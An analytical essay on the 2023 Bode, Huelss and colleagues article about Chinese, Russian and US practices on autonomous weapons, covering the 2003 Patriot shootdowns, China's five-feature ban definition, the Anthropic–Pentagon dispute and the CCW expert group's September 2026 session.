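# Chinese, Russian and US practices on autonomous weapons and the prospects for global rules

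## The 2023 article and its claim that military practice creates norms

An autonomous weapon system, or autonomous weapon, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. It need not use artificial intelligence (AI). Since the late 1970s, some warships have carried guns that can track and fire at incoming missiles on their own. Governments began to discuss rules for autonomous weapons at the United Nations in 2014, but by 2023 they still had no treaty. In *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons*, Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023) tried to explain why by comparing China, Russia and the United States. They also made the broader claim that the way armed forces build and operate weapons is already settling how much human control over force counts as enough, while diplomats are still talking.

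The article's opening example is the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition (an armed drone that waits over an area and then dives onto a target). In March 2021, a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that Kargu-2s had hunted down retreating fighters allied with the commander Khalifa Haftar, apparently without direct human control. The manufacturer, STM, denied this. Its chief executive said the drone uses autonomy mainly to navigate and cannot select a target and attack unless an operator pushes a button. Many news outlets nonetheless presented the episode as the first battlefield use of an autonomous weapon.

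Outsiders could not settle the matter. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode 2025) notes that before the panel's report STM had advertised the Kargu-2 as having "both autonomous and manual modes", and that even facial recognition had been mentioned as a possible feature. Such a drone presumably looks the same from the ground in either mode, so only the people who launched it would know which they had chosen, and they have little reason to tell.

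### The authors and their evidence

Ingvild Bode, Hendrik Huelss, Anna Nadibaidze and Guangyu Qiao-Franco of the University of Southern Denmark's Center for War Studies wrote the article with Tom Watts of Royal Holloway in London. It came out of AutoNorms, a project that Bode has led since August 2020 with about €1.5 million from the European Research Council. According to CORDIS's *Transforming Norms Research through Practices*, the European Union's official summary of the project, the team studies how norms on autonomous weapons form in China, France, India, Japan, Russia and the United States. It looks for these norms in the armed forces, international politics, technologies with both civilian and military uses, and the popular imagination.

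The three-country comparison is based on official policy papers, statements to the UN, secondary literature and the researchers' own observation of the UN meetings. They did not watch anyone operate a weapon. Bode said in an interview (Ruigrok 2026, *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*) that the team cannot directly observe military exercises, least of all in Russia and China. Instead, it reads manufacturers' brochures and press releases, compares military systems with better documented civilian ones, and talks to officials in private. The article's evidence is therefore most direct on diplomacy, while its account of what operators do rests mainly on an earlier study of air defence.

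### The forum in Geneva

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 states parties in 2026. Its members can add protocols on particular weapons, as they did for blinding lasers in 1995. Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts (the expert group) has dealt with autonomous weapons. When the article appeared, this group had a mandate only to discuss possible measures, whereas earlier groups of this kind had prepared negotiations on new law.

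The CCW decides by consensus, so a single state party can block a proposal that all the others support. By early 2023 the expert group's only tangible result was a list of 11 non-binding Guiding Principles from 2019, which supporters of a ban consider weak. One of the principles concerns human-machine interaction, or how people and a weapon's automated functions work together. States agreed that this interaction matters but not on how good the human side of it has to be. In the 2023 article's theory, military practice fills this gap.

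### How a practice becomes a norm

Bode and colleagues define a practice as a patterned action in a social context, such as designing, testing or operating a weapon, or negotiating in a UN forum. A norm is a shared understanding of what is appropriate, whether or not it is written into law. Scholars of international relations usually look for the origins of norms in public debate, an approach Bode and Huelss had already criticised in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (2018).

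Bode and Huelss later separated norms from international law altogether. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (2022) argues that routine ways of using a weapon can change what counts as acceptable, even though they are neither codified in treaties nor part of customary law, which requires "a general practice accepted as law". It gives the example of armed drones. Once some states had them, those states came to see targeted killing as an acceptable use of force, a marked break with earlier understandings.

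With autonomous weapons, the process begins in design. A weapon that finds its own targets needs a target profile, a set of measurable traits such as weight, sound or radar signature that its software treats as a match. A narrow profile will miss real threats, such as a missile that flies a little slower than the engineers assumed, while a broad one will also match objects that nobody wanted to hit. Somebody has to decide which error is worse, and therefore whose safety to put at risk. That judgement enters the weapon as a technical setting, and the people who make it need not disclose it or even think of it as a judgement. The data used to develop the targeting software can hide similar choices if they over-represent some objects and leave out others.

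Operating routines also rest on assumptions. A military may put a person "in the loop", where the system attacks only after the person approves, or "on the loop", where it attacks unless the person intervenes. Both arrangements depend on a view, which armed forces seldom state openly, of how far the crew should trust the system's output.

In the 2025 note, Bode traces automated air defence to the 1960s, when designers doubted that people could react fast enough to low-flying anti-ship missiles. At least 89 states now operate air defence systems of some kind. With successive upgrades, software took over more of the work of detecting, identifying and tracking targets, and the operator moved from controlling the weapon to watching it. Nobody decided to reduce the human role, and Bode calls the resulting norm unintentional. After decades of repetition, the reduced role looked normal and, in the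 authors' view, came to look appropriate.

In the last step, the norm spreads without public debate. Much of the relevant practice happens at sites closed to outsiders, and the weapons proliferate. According to CORDIS's summary of the project's findings, states avoided the subject in three ways when it reached the UN. Some ignored existing weapons, others said these weapons did not belong in the discussion because they have human operators, and some presented them as best practice. The United States, for example, cited its Phalanx and Aegis air defence systems as models of appropriate human-machine interaction.

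### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The evidence for this account comes mainly from *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), which catalogues the automated and autonomous features of 28 air defence systems and examines a handful of disasters in detail, including the downing of three airliners. Its best documented case is the Patriot, an American surface-to-air missile system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

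The Patriot's radar tracks objects in the air, and its software classifies each one as an aircraft or a particular type of missile. In semi-automatic mode the crew must authorise every launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless the crew stops it. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017), engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. The Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with the Patriot since the late 1970s, and the Army asked the laboratory to find out what had gone wrong.

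In March 2003 the Patriot's software classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The jet did not answer the electronic query that identifies friendly aircraft. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. Commanders then ordered launchers to stay on standby so that someone could recheck a target before any engagement, but they left the system in automatic mode. On 2 April electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screens. A battalion-level officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor found no missile and homed in on a nearby US Navy F-18. Three airmen died in the two incidents, which were two of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the campaign.

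Bode and colleagues draw on human factors research for three conditions of meaningful human control, none of which the Patriot crews met. Operators must understand how the system makes targeting decisions, understand the situation around them, and be able to question the system's output.

The operators did not know their system well enough. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad because they reflected the many types in use around the world instead of the ones Iraq was known to have. The Army knew from exercises that classification and the friend-or-foe query were unreliable, but it treated this as a software fault that engineers would soon fix. Bode and Watts found that operators were unaware of known weaknesses. In the F-18 case, the officer either did not know that "ready" would mean "fire" in that mode or forgot it under pressure.

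Their grasp of the situation was no better, more because of the job than the individuals. A general who wrote to Hawley's laboratory described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at staying alert while a machine runs smoothly, and when it stops doing so, they are slow to work out what is happening. The Army had also trained its crews to trust the software and react quickly rather than question the output. It cut their training after the first Gulf War because the automatic mode seemed to have done so well. A 22-year-old second lieutenant, fresh out of training, made the decision about the Tornado.

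In response, higher command took away the Patriot units' authority to fire without specific permission, even in self-defence, and Army instructors began teaching crews how to query the system's classifications. Hawley acknowledges these changes but adds that training did not become much longer and that tests of new software still produce the same kind of incident.

One US legal requirement fits the article's theory better than anything in the shootdowns, because routine has determined what the requirement means in practice. Since 1987 US law has required an "affirmative human decision" before such missile defences use lethal fire, but no one has ever defined the phrase. In Hawley's experience, developers and commanders consider little more than "a warm body" at the control station enough to meet the duty of human control.

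### A norm, or only a habit?

A sceptic could still object that the article describes only behaviour, since soldiers do many things by routine that they would not defend as right. Bode (2023), in *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity*, responds by distinguishing normality, where repetition makes something seem ordinary, from normativity, which carries an idea of what ought to be. Bode holds that air defence and similar weapons have produced both. In the April 2026 interview with Ruigrok, Bode offered slavery as a comparison, saying it was once a norm because it expressed an idea of proper behaviour, even though not everyone shared that idea and people now reject it utterly.

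Slavery is a vivid example of how a norm can be contested and wrong, but it is an easier case because it had open defenders. The practice at issue here has hardly any. A better test is how people react when the routine goes badly. The US Army called its rate of friendly fire unacceptable, and its board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the officer who had failed to abort the F-18 engagement. That recommendation makes sense only if the Army still thought of the officer as the person in control. However, American statements in Geneva praising Phalanx and Aegis do defend the routine in public.

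The claim about normality is therefore well supported. The claim about normativity has support for the general arrangement in which a person supervises a fast machine, but much less for the poor supervision that tends to come with it. The article reports no state arguing that a crew need not understand its own weapon.

The most direct published criticism is of the 2022 book *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*, which makes the same case about air defence. In a review for Air University Press, the US Navy commander Jason Highley objects that every failure in the book was rooted in human error, so the link to autonomy is weak and some of the cases even support more automation. He adds that the book overlooks far more numerous successes. He argues that Aegis engages only as people have instructed it to, that they can switch off its automatic modes at any time, and that the system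 lets them see afterwards exactly why it acted.

The Patriot record supports the article's position on human error. Hawley warned in an unpublished 1992 paper that relying on the automatic mode would lead to trouble, and a senior member of the Army's investigating team later said that the paper had predicted everything that happened. The operators are hardly the only ones responsible for errors that an expert could foresee eleven years ahead. A clear record after the event also does not help a crew that has only one minute to act. The complaint about successes is stronger. Bode told Ruigrok that failures provide more information because a crisis makes people talk and produces reports. That is a fair reason to study failures, and they can show how control breaks down, but cases chosen because they went wrong cannot show how often this happens.

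### From air defence to other weapons

The argument that speed requires autonomy applies poorly to a drone like the Kargu-2. In air defence, the attacker determines how quickly the defender must respond. Despite his criticism, Hawley thinks near-autonomous operation is clearly necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, which would overwhelm human operators. An army that sends a loitering munition to look for a vehicle is usually under no such time pressure.

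Other parts of the analysis apply better to loitering munitions, which at least 15 militaries operate and to which Bode extended it in 2025. The models designed for use against people can stay in the air for between 15 minutes and six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres, so whoever launches one may not know where, or against what, it will strike. This arguably makes the situation harder for operators to understand than it was for the Patriot crews. Most of these munitions also appear to have a latent ability to attack without approval, but the evidence is largely what manufacturers say about their products, and the Libyan case shows how little such claims can establish about actual use.

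The same note covers AI decision-support systems, software that helps staff analyse data and propose targets before any weapon is involved. Bode worries that people defer to the output or have too little time to check it. Most open reporting concerns the American Project Maven and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. Bode treats these few cases as representative, which is more an assumption than a finding.

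The 2023 article puts most weight on control at the moment of use, but Nathan Wood, of Hamburg University of Technology, argues that limits and targeting parameters set in advance can preserve control and responsibility even when nobody supervises the weapon live. Bode and Watts partly answered this view in 2021, when they argued that air defence systems already operate under limits on what they may hit, where and when, and that those limits have failed. The Tornado was shot down because of a parameter set in advance, but that shows the parameter was bad, and Wood could answer that the remedy is a better one.

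The team's later work pays more attention to such earlier choices. *Map of Practices* (Nadibaidze, 2025) reports on a follow-up project, AutoPractices, which asked 47 experts from the military, industry, law, academia and civil society how to strengthen human agency from before a weapon's development to its retirement. Their suggestions include interfaces that show users when a system is not working as planned, and a rule against reducing human decisions to a veto or nominal approval. The 2023 article states that practices had already made a diminished quality of human control seem appropriate. *Map of Practices* is more cautious, stating that current practices "have the potential to lead to" less human agency, although a note by Bode from the same year keeps the stronger claim.

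If military routine can erode human control without a treaty, the theory implies that better routine can also restore some of it without one, and an armed force could start on its own. Whether the three largest developers of these weapons want to do so depends on their interests.

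## China: support for banning a narrowly defined weapon

Of the three states, only China has called for a treaty to ban autonomous weapons. It is also developing drones and munitions that need very little human involvement. The two policies are compatible because China defines the weapon it would ban narrowly.

### The blinding laser precedent

In the early years of the UN talks, the United States promoted national weapons reviews. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires states parties to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. According to Bode and colleagues, the Chinese delegation argued in 2016 that such reviews were not enough and that existing law was not robust. It proposed a treaty like the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which banned the weapons before they came into general use.

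The 1995 protocol prohibits only lasers designed to blind people permanently. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances or guide bombs, even if one accidentally blinds somebody. A similar ban on autonomous weapons would prohibit one kind without restricting related technology.

The analogy with blinding lasers has a weakness. Their makers must intend them to blind people, and that intention tends to show in the product. Autonomy, however, depends largely on software, and the dispute over the Kargu-2 showed how hard it is to tell from outside which mode a drone was in.

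### The five features, applied to a loitering munition

China defined the weapon by five features in a 2018 position paper for the expert group. The weapon carries enough explosive, or some other means, to be lethal. It carries out its whole task without human intervention or control. Nobody can stop it once it has started. Its effects are indiscriminate, meaning that it kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios, and targets". Finally, it evolves by learning from its surroundings and extending its own abilities "in a way exceeding human expectations".

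Bode and colleagues call all five features essential. Gerald Mako of Cambridge University, in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), also reads the ban as covering only weapons that have all five.

An operator might send a loitering munition to circle over an area 10 kilometres away. The munition's software compares its camera images with stored images of tanks, and the munition picks a tank and dives at it. The operator watches the video and can call the munition back until the last few seconds. Most people would call this an autonomous weapon, because it selects its own target and attacks it if the operator does nothing. If the manufacturer also sold a version without a radio link, so that the enemy could not jam it, nobody could recall that version after launch.

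| Feature | Munition that an operator can recall | Version without a radio link |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes |
| No human control during the whole task | No, because the operator can intervene | Yes, unless choosing the search area counts as control |
| Impossible to terminate | No | Yes |
| Indiscriminate effects | No, because it looks for tanks | No, for the same reason |
| Evolution | No, because its software stays fixed in flight | No, for the same reason |

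The recallable munition has only one of the five features. The second version is far more worrying, since it finds and kills without supervision and no one can call it off, but it also falls outside the ban. It may well mistake a tractor for a tank, but that would be a targeting error, whereas the Chinese text describes a machine that attacks regardless of what the target is.

Probably no army would want a weapon with all five features, because it would be as dangerous to its owners as to anyone else. International humanitarian law already forbids weapons that by their nature cannot distinguish between soldiers and civilians, so the fourth feature would limit the ban to weapons that are already unlawful. This is hard to reconcile with China's argument that existing law is too weak.

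In a 2021 position paper, China used a broader definition. It backed a global promise to forgo fully autonomous weapons, meaning those that choose and attack targets without the possibility of "human suspension at any time". On its own, that wording would cover the munition without a radio link, because nobody could suspend its attack. But China returned to the five features in a 2022 working paper.

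### Unacceptable weapons and the rest

The 2022 paper listed the five features as characteristics of "unacceptable" systems, which states should prohibit. According to the Lieber Institute article, China would regulate all other systems to guarantee "appropriate" human involvement. These weapons could have a good deal of autonomy as long as they were "always under human control".

This refinement matters because China no longer has to treat everything outside the ban as harmless. Its value depends on what counts as appropriate, and Mako thinks the Chinese wording fits a supervisor "on the loop", who can intervene, better than a person who approves each attack. Patriot crews were supervising in this way in 2003 when their system shot down a friendly F-18. A rule that required only that someone be able to intervene would allow that arrangement.

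China has a case for defining the banned weapons narrowly. Its delegates say that they are balancing humanitarian principles against legitimate security needs, and that states must agree on what they are regulating before they can negotiate about it. Bode and colleagues acknowledge that the 2018 definition offers conceptual clarity. A broad ban might also cover air defence systems already in wide use, which would give many of the CCW's members a reason to resist it. Because the CCW decides by consensus, any member could veto a broad ban, so a narrow one that all members accept may be worth more.

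The narrow ban weakens that argument because it would prohibit weapons that states are unlikely to build anyway. The Lieber Institute article objects that the threshold leaves out a wide range of emerging weapons, many of which China is developing. Some of these could fail to tell civilians from combatants, or behave unpredictably in cluttered surroundings, while falling far short of having all five features. Mako also notes that commanders must answer for unlawful attacks, but accountability is harder to assign when a machine does most of the target selection and a person has only "appropriate" involvement. States that want a wider ban mostly base their proposals on the degree of autonomy and human control, rather than on a list like China's.

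### Fear of American superiority

Bode and colleagues attribute China's support for a ban mainly to geopolitics. China does raise ethical dangers such as the indiscriminate use of force, but its statements dwell on arms races and escalation. In its 2021 paper, it warned that technologically advanced states might use autonomous weapons to "start a war or pursue hegemony". After watching the United States defeat Iraq within weeks in 1991 and use drones across the Middle East after 2001, many Chinese analysts came to see it as the leader in military robotics and AI, and a treaty might hold this rival back.

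This worry has lasted, and there is good evidence for it. On 8 October 2026 Sun Xiaobo, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, told a UN General Assembly committee that countries should not use AI to seek "absolute military superiority". In the same speech, reported in China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026), he accused the United States of pursuing "absolute strategic superiority" through its nuclear arrangements with allies.

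Fear of American superiority only partly explains China's policy. A ban on weapons with all five features would not restrain the United States either, because nobody has shown that it is building any. If China's main aim were to hold back a stronger rival, it would be expected to want a broad ban. Its support for a narrow one suggests that it cares more about remaining free to develop autonomous weapons itself, perhaps because it expects to catch up.

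Reputation may be another motive. The Lieber Institute article describes the Chinese stance as comfortable and low-risk, because it lets China endorse humanitarian principles without giving up supervised autonomy. Chinese state media can also easily criticize the other two powers. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan 2026), a report carried by the news agency Xinhua in September 2026, relays a *Washington Post* investigation into how US and Russian diplomats cut safeguards out of a UN text. It does not mention what China wanted from the text. A single wire story proves little about official motives, but it shows how China can gain from the talks without pressing for anything.

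### What is known about the weapons

China's 2019 defence white paper refers to "intelligentised" warfare, in which algorithms and automation become central to how armies fight. Bode and colleagues write that China, with a strategy much like those of Russia and the United States, is developing uncrewed armed aircraft, vessels and ground vehicles that need little human help. Civilian plans such as Made in China 2025 and the 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan support this effort by funding work on image recognition and other technologies that armed forces can also use.

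The article's examples include the CH-4, an attack and reconnaissance drone; the Divine Eagle, another large drone; and robots armed with machine guns, which companies have displayed at trade shows in Beijing and Zhuhai. The most relevant are three loitering munitions, the CH-901, CM-501 and WS-43, which can reportedly fly autonomously and identify and locate targets.

That last claim covers only finding a target, and an operator may still have to approve the strike. The only evidence for the claim is a secondary source from 2020. Bode and colleagues report no case in which a Chinese munition chose and struck a target without an operator. China has fought no major war since 1979, so there is no recent combat record to compare with the brochures.

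At a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, China showed uncrewed combat aircraft, large underwater drones and four-legged robots. The parade is decent evidence that these vehicles exist, but it does not show whether a person or the machine would choose the targets. Mako says China is developing many of the weapons its definition exempts, which is plausible, but he does not name any.

The article's theory is that military practice creates norms, but its evidence on China consists of policy papers, product claims and exhibitions, with nothing like the Patriot inquiries. These sources show that China intends to move towards autonomy, but they cannot show what level of human control Chinese soldiers have come to regard as acceptable.

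China's rules, like its weapons, are hard to examine. The government has published several documents on the ethics and standardisation of civilian AI, including governance principles in 2019 and guidelines for national standards in 2020, which aim to keep AI under human control. In 2023 Bode and colleagues knew of no published national law against developing autonomous weapons, and of little information on whether the military was preparing its own restrictions. They left open whether civilian restraint would spread to the armed forces. Article 36 requires China to review its new weapons, but according to the Lieber Institute article, China discloses very little about how it does so, which is also true of other major powers. Outsiders would therefore find it difficult to check a Chinese promise of "appropriate" human involvement.

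### China's position in 2025 and 2026

For most of this period China kept to its established position. It told the General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2025 that it supported negotiating a legally binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", meaning after states had agreed on a working definition and the scope of the rules. The following month it abstained on a resolution urging progress towards such an instrument, while Russia and the United States voted against it. Mako wrote in March 2026 that the five-feature threshold had not changed and that there was no reason to expect a shift soon.

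In a speech in October 2026, Sun gave four principles for military AI: human control, responsible use, differentiated regulation and inclusive consultation. "Differentiated regulation" is presumably another name for the division between unacceptable weapons and the rest. Later that month the committee voted on a resolution calling for negotiations. China was not among the five opponents listed in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026), but that does not show that it voted in favour.

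China seems to have gone a little further at the review conference in November. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of reporting by the *Guardian*, lists China among the states that "expressed support or willingness" for a new protocol. A CCW protocol would be legally binding, so this could mean China now regards the conditions as ripe. But the phrase covers anything from enthusiasm to a lack of objection, and the summary quotes no Chinese delegate. It also puts European and NATO states in the same group, but says Britain, France and Germany resisted a binding law.

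The accounts of who blocked the result at least do not name China. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was downgraded overnight from a protocol to an "instrument" of uncertain legal status, and blames those two countries. Because Russia objected, China never had to show what it would accept.

Some in China may instead be interested in a deal between the great powers. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel in the Chinese army, said in Beijing in mid-2026 that China and the United States should lead the rule-making and not wait for Europe (Yang, 2026, *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*). Zhou no longer speaks for the army, but American officials said during the November conference that Xi Jinping and Donald Trump had discussed human control over autonomous weapons that week.

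Bode and colleagues called China's support for a ban "qualified", and it still is. China may have relaxed its condition about timing, but the only evidence for that is one second-hand sentence. Its definition matters more, and there is no sign that China has relaxed it. A protocol based on the five features would not oblige China to withdraw any weapon it is known to have. Bode and colleagues' broader criticism, that China has held back regulation, is now harder to defend for the votes and the final bargaining, where Russia and the United States did the blocking.

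## Russia and the United States: opposition to binding rules

Russia and the United States both tell the expert group that existing law is enough to govern autonomous weapons. In September 2026 their diplomats reportedly cut the same safeguards from a UN document. But the United States has had a written policy on human judgment over such weapons since 2012 and has promoted it in Geneva, while Russia says each state should decide for itself how to control its weapons.

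### Russia's arguments

Russia's main argument is that international humanitarian law applies to every weapon, so an attack on civilians is just as unlawful when software picks the target as when a soldier does. In a 2021 statement quoted by Bode and colleagues, Russia called this law "sufficient". States that want a treaty answer that the law places duties on governments and people, not on machines, so there may be nobody to hold accountable when a machine picks the wrong target. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, described that concern to reporters in March 2026 (Al-Monitor, 2026).

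The legal argument depends on states obeying the law. On 14 July 2022 Russia fired Kalibr cruise missiles at the Ukrainian city of Vinnytsia. It said that these "high-precision" weapons had hit a meeting of military officials, but they hit a residential area and killed more than 20 civilians. The strike makes it hard to accept Russia's assurance that existing law will restrain its forces. It is not evidence of how an autonomous weapon would perform, because the Kalibr is not one.

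Russian delegates have also called regulation "premature" and the debate "speculative". They say that autonomous weapons are a future technology with no agreed definition, and that the expert group should leave existing automated systems alone. Bode and colleagues point out that the same delegates cite experience with existing systems to argue that autonomy makes weapons more precise. If today's partial autonomy is a fair guide to the benefits of full autonomy, it is an equally fair guide to the dangers, and Russia has no grounds for keeping cases like the Patriot shootdowns out of the discussion.

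Russia says it is committed to human control but wants each state to choose the "specific forms and methods". Such a rule would allow anything a government was willing to call control. A Russian diplomat was blunter in a UN debate in May 2023. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, a commentary for a Canadian think tank, quotes the diplomat as acknowledging that many delegations prioritized human control and adding, "For the Russian Federation, the priorities are somewhat different."

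Bode and colleagues think Russia takes this position because it wants as much freedom as possible to modernise its armed forces and because its leaders regard it as a great power. The consensus rule serves both purposes, and the researchers expect Russia to stay out of any forum where it cannot block a proposal.

Russia has also used procedural demands to slow the talks, holding up substantive discussion at the expert group's meetings in March and July 2022. According to the United Nations transcript of 31 August 2026, Russia accepted that week's rules of procedure only on the understanding that campaign groups would not "politicise" the work or accuse any state. If they did, its consent would lapse.

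### Russian AI in Ukraine

In early 2023 Bode and colleagues described Russia's use of AI and autonomy in Ukraine as minimal, based on outside observers' reports. Russian officials claimed far more. The head of the defence ministry's new AI department, announced in September 2022, said that almost all of the country's high-precision weapons incorporated AI.

"Minimal" was a fair description in 2022 but is now out of date. During 2023 the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition, became one of the army's main weapons against Ukrainian artillery. Strike videos show its software locking onto a vehicle and holding the lock until impact. An operator has normally picked the vehicle by then, so the videos are evidence of automated steering, not of an autonomous weapon. The manufacturer, ZALA, has said that newer versions can recognise targets themselves, but this is a company's claim about its own product,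 like STM's early advertising for the Kargu-2.

There is better evidence for the V2U, an attack drone that Ukraine's military intelligence service described in June 2025. The service said the V2U searches for and selects targets on its own, and it listed an Nvidia processor module among the drone's parts. Such a module can run image recognition on board, without a radio link, which makes the claimed capability plausible. But the hardware does not prove that a V2U ever chose a particular target without an operator, and the claim comes from a country at war with Russia. If the claim is right, Russia is already using the kind of weapon that its diplomats describe as a future development.

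### The American directive

American policy grew out of a fear of losing a military lead. In November 2014, the same year the UN talks began, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced what became known as the Third Offset Strategy, a plan to stay ahead of China and Russia through new technology, centred on autonomous systems, robotics and AI. The first two offsets had relied on nuclear weapons and then on precision-guided ones.

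Bode and colleagues connect this strategy to a change in US diplomacy. In 2013 US delegates saw value in discussing fully autonomous weapons, as long as the talks excluded the remotely piloted drones that US forces were flying in the Middle East. As rivalry with China and Russia came to dominate defence planning, the delegates talked more about the opportunities. By 2018 they were urging states to encourage innovation "rather than trying to stigmatize or ban" it.

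The Pentagon already had a rule by then, Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012. It does not prohibit autonomous weapons but requires that they be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must approve certain weapons before development and again before use. The 2023 revision kept the phrase and the reviews, and added the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which include reliability and traceability.

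In a 2018 paper for the expert group, the United States called "appropriate" a flexible term and said no single level of judgment suits every situation. This flexibility is reasonable because a ship's crew facing a salvo of missiles has no time to approve each shot, while a drone crew watching a parked truck does.

But the phrase sets no minimum level of human judgment. Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition into a valley where intelligence has reported tanks. Deciding where and when to launch it requires judgment. If that is enough, nobody has to check the target it dives at. Whether it is enough depends on the context, which the launching state assesses for itself. Many other states ask for human control instead, a stricter standard because somebody must be able to understand and stop the attack. The United States also cites its own air defence systems as models, so its existing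 practice helps to define what is appropriate. Bode and colleagues conclude that Washington has used the concept to shape the global debate without binding its own weapons programmes.

That criticism of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is a little harsh. The directive gives officials the power to stop a bad weapon, and it appears to have no published Chinese equivalent. Its main weakness is that the Pentagon can rewrite it without anyone else's approval. Tan reports that in June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering an update within 90 days. By late September the 90 days were nearly over, and according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), the Pentagon had still not released the new version.

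Hiebert describes a January 2026 memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers" to military AI. Those barriers could easily include the senior review of new weapons. He also foresaw AI agents being used in everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", meaning the steps from finding a target to striking it.

The Pentagon is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to unify its drone efforts. If practice creates norms, as Bode and colleagues argue, this command could matter more than the directive's wording, because its training and routines would help shape how much supervision crews come to consider enough.

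### Could autonomy spare civilians?

The strongest American argument is humanitarian. A weapon that guides itself onto a tank is less likely to miss and hit a nearby house. A munition that can deactivate itself leaves nothing live for a child to pick up years later. Software can alert a commander to civilians whom the staff have overlooked. A robot under attack can wait to shoot until it has identified the target, since nobody on its own side dies if it waits too long. Soldiers also kill civilians out of fear, exhaustion and anger, which do not affect machines. If these benefits are real, a ban would cause the kind of suffering the CCW exists to prevent, including deaths.

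Russian officials make a similar case and add that machines would be free of their operators' moral beliefs. This is an odd advantage to claim, since such beliefs can also stop a soldier from firing.

Bode and colleagues do not deny that autonomy can make a weapon more accurate. They directly object to the US argument on political grounds, because its emphasis on opportunities left less room for critical discussion in Geneva. Their account of target profiles and poorly informed crews also implies a more substantial objection. An accurate weapon can still hit the wrong target, as the Patriot did when it shot down the British Tornado.

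The Patriot case cannot show whether autonomous weapons would kill more civilians than human soldiers do. The article gives no figures on this, including from the American side, so the humanitarian case remains a plausible prediction.

Even if the forecast is right, it counts against a total ban, not against regulation. Most of the benefits depend on the weapon working as its designers expect, which rules could require. Hegseth also made the argument harder for American diplomats to present when, as Hiebert notes, he promised "Maximum lethality, not tepid legality" in September 2025.

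### Google in 2018, Anthropic in 2026

The Third Offset Strategy relied on commercial technology, so companies could refuse to take part. In 2018, after protests by its employees, Google withdrew from Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Bode and colleagues judged that such protests had not fundamentally disrupted cooperation between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, supports that judgement. According to Hiebert, Anthropic refused to license its models for mass domestic surveillance or for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The company said the second refusal would hold until its models could be relied on not to hit civilians or friendly soldiers. On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred it from doing business with military contractors. OpenAI signed a replacement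 deal the same day, and the head of its robotics team resigned in protest a few days later.

Google chose to give up a contract, whereas the Pentagon punished Anthropic for its terms. Neither refusal slowed the military much, because other suppliers were ready to step in. Project Maven had meanwhile grown into a decision-making platform, the Maven Smart System, that included Claude. American forces reportedly used Claude for operations in Iran within hours of the ban. Hiebert also reports that legal experts expected the government's case against Anthropic to fail in court.

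OpenAI's deal allows its models to run only in the cloud. The company's head of national security argued that they therefore cannot be built directly into weapons, which need a model on board. This limit would probably keep OpenAI's software out of a weapon like the V2U, but it would not prevent staff from using the software to choose targets.

The human role may be shrinking fastest in that office. The *Washington Post* reported that the US military used Anthropic's chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. If one person had checked them around the clock, each target would have received about 86 seconds. With ten people working at the same time, each would have received about 14 minutes. The report does not give the number of reviewers. A chatbot that proposes targets is not an autonomous weapon, but a rule requiring people to review such targets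 before an attack would apply to it directly. The expert group's draft included such a rule until September.

### The September 2026 session

The expert group held the last session of its three-year mandate in Geneva from 31 August to 4 September 2026. It had to agree on a non-binding "set of elements" that could later become the basis of a treaty, and a majority supported the draft. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported on the last day that the US position had hardened over the previous six months. The United States wanted something closer to guidelines than a treaty, as did Russia, India and Turkey, and had formally approached at least six governments for support.

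The week began with debate over the definition, which the United States wanted to limit to systems that engage a target "with lethal force". Russia asked for the words "causing death to a person", because the definition would otherwise include attacks that only damaged infrastructure. Under the Russian wording, the rules might not cover a drone that found and destroyed an empty power station on its own at all, much as China's narrow definition excludes many weapons. France had already argued against defining lethality, because humanitarian law contains no such definition. On another point, Russia wanted to broaden the text to cover systems whose sensors, command functions and weapons are in separate units.

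Before the final closed meeting, In den Bosch stated for the record how he understood the result. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended. A system still falls within it if people choose only a class of targets and the system selects which ones to attack. The munition searching for tanks in a valley would therefore be covered. Pakistan had warned on the first day that leaving out such weapons would defeat the purpose of the text.

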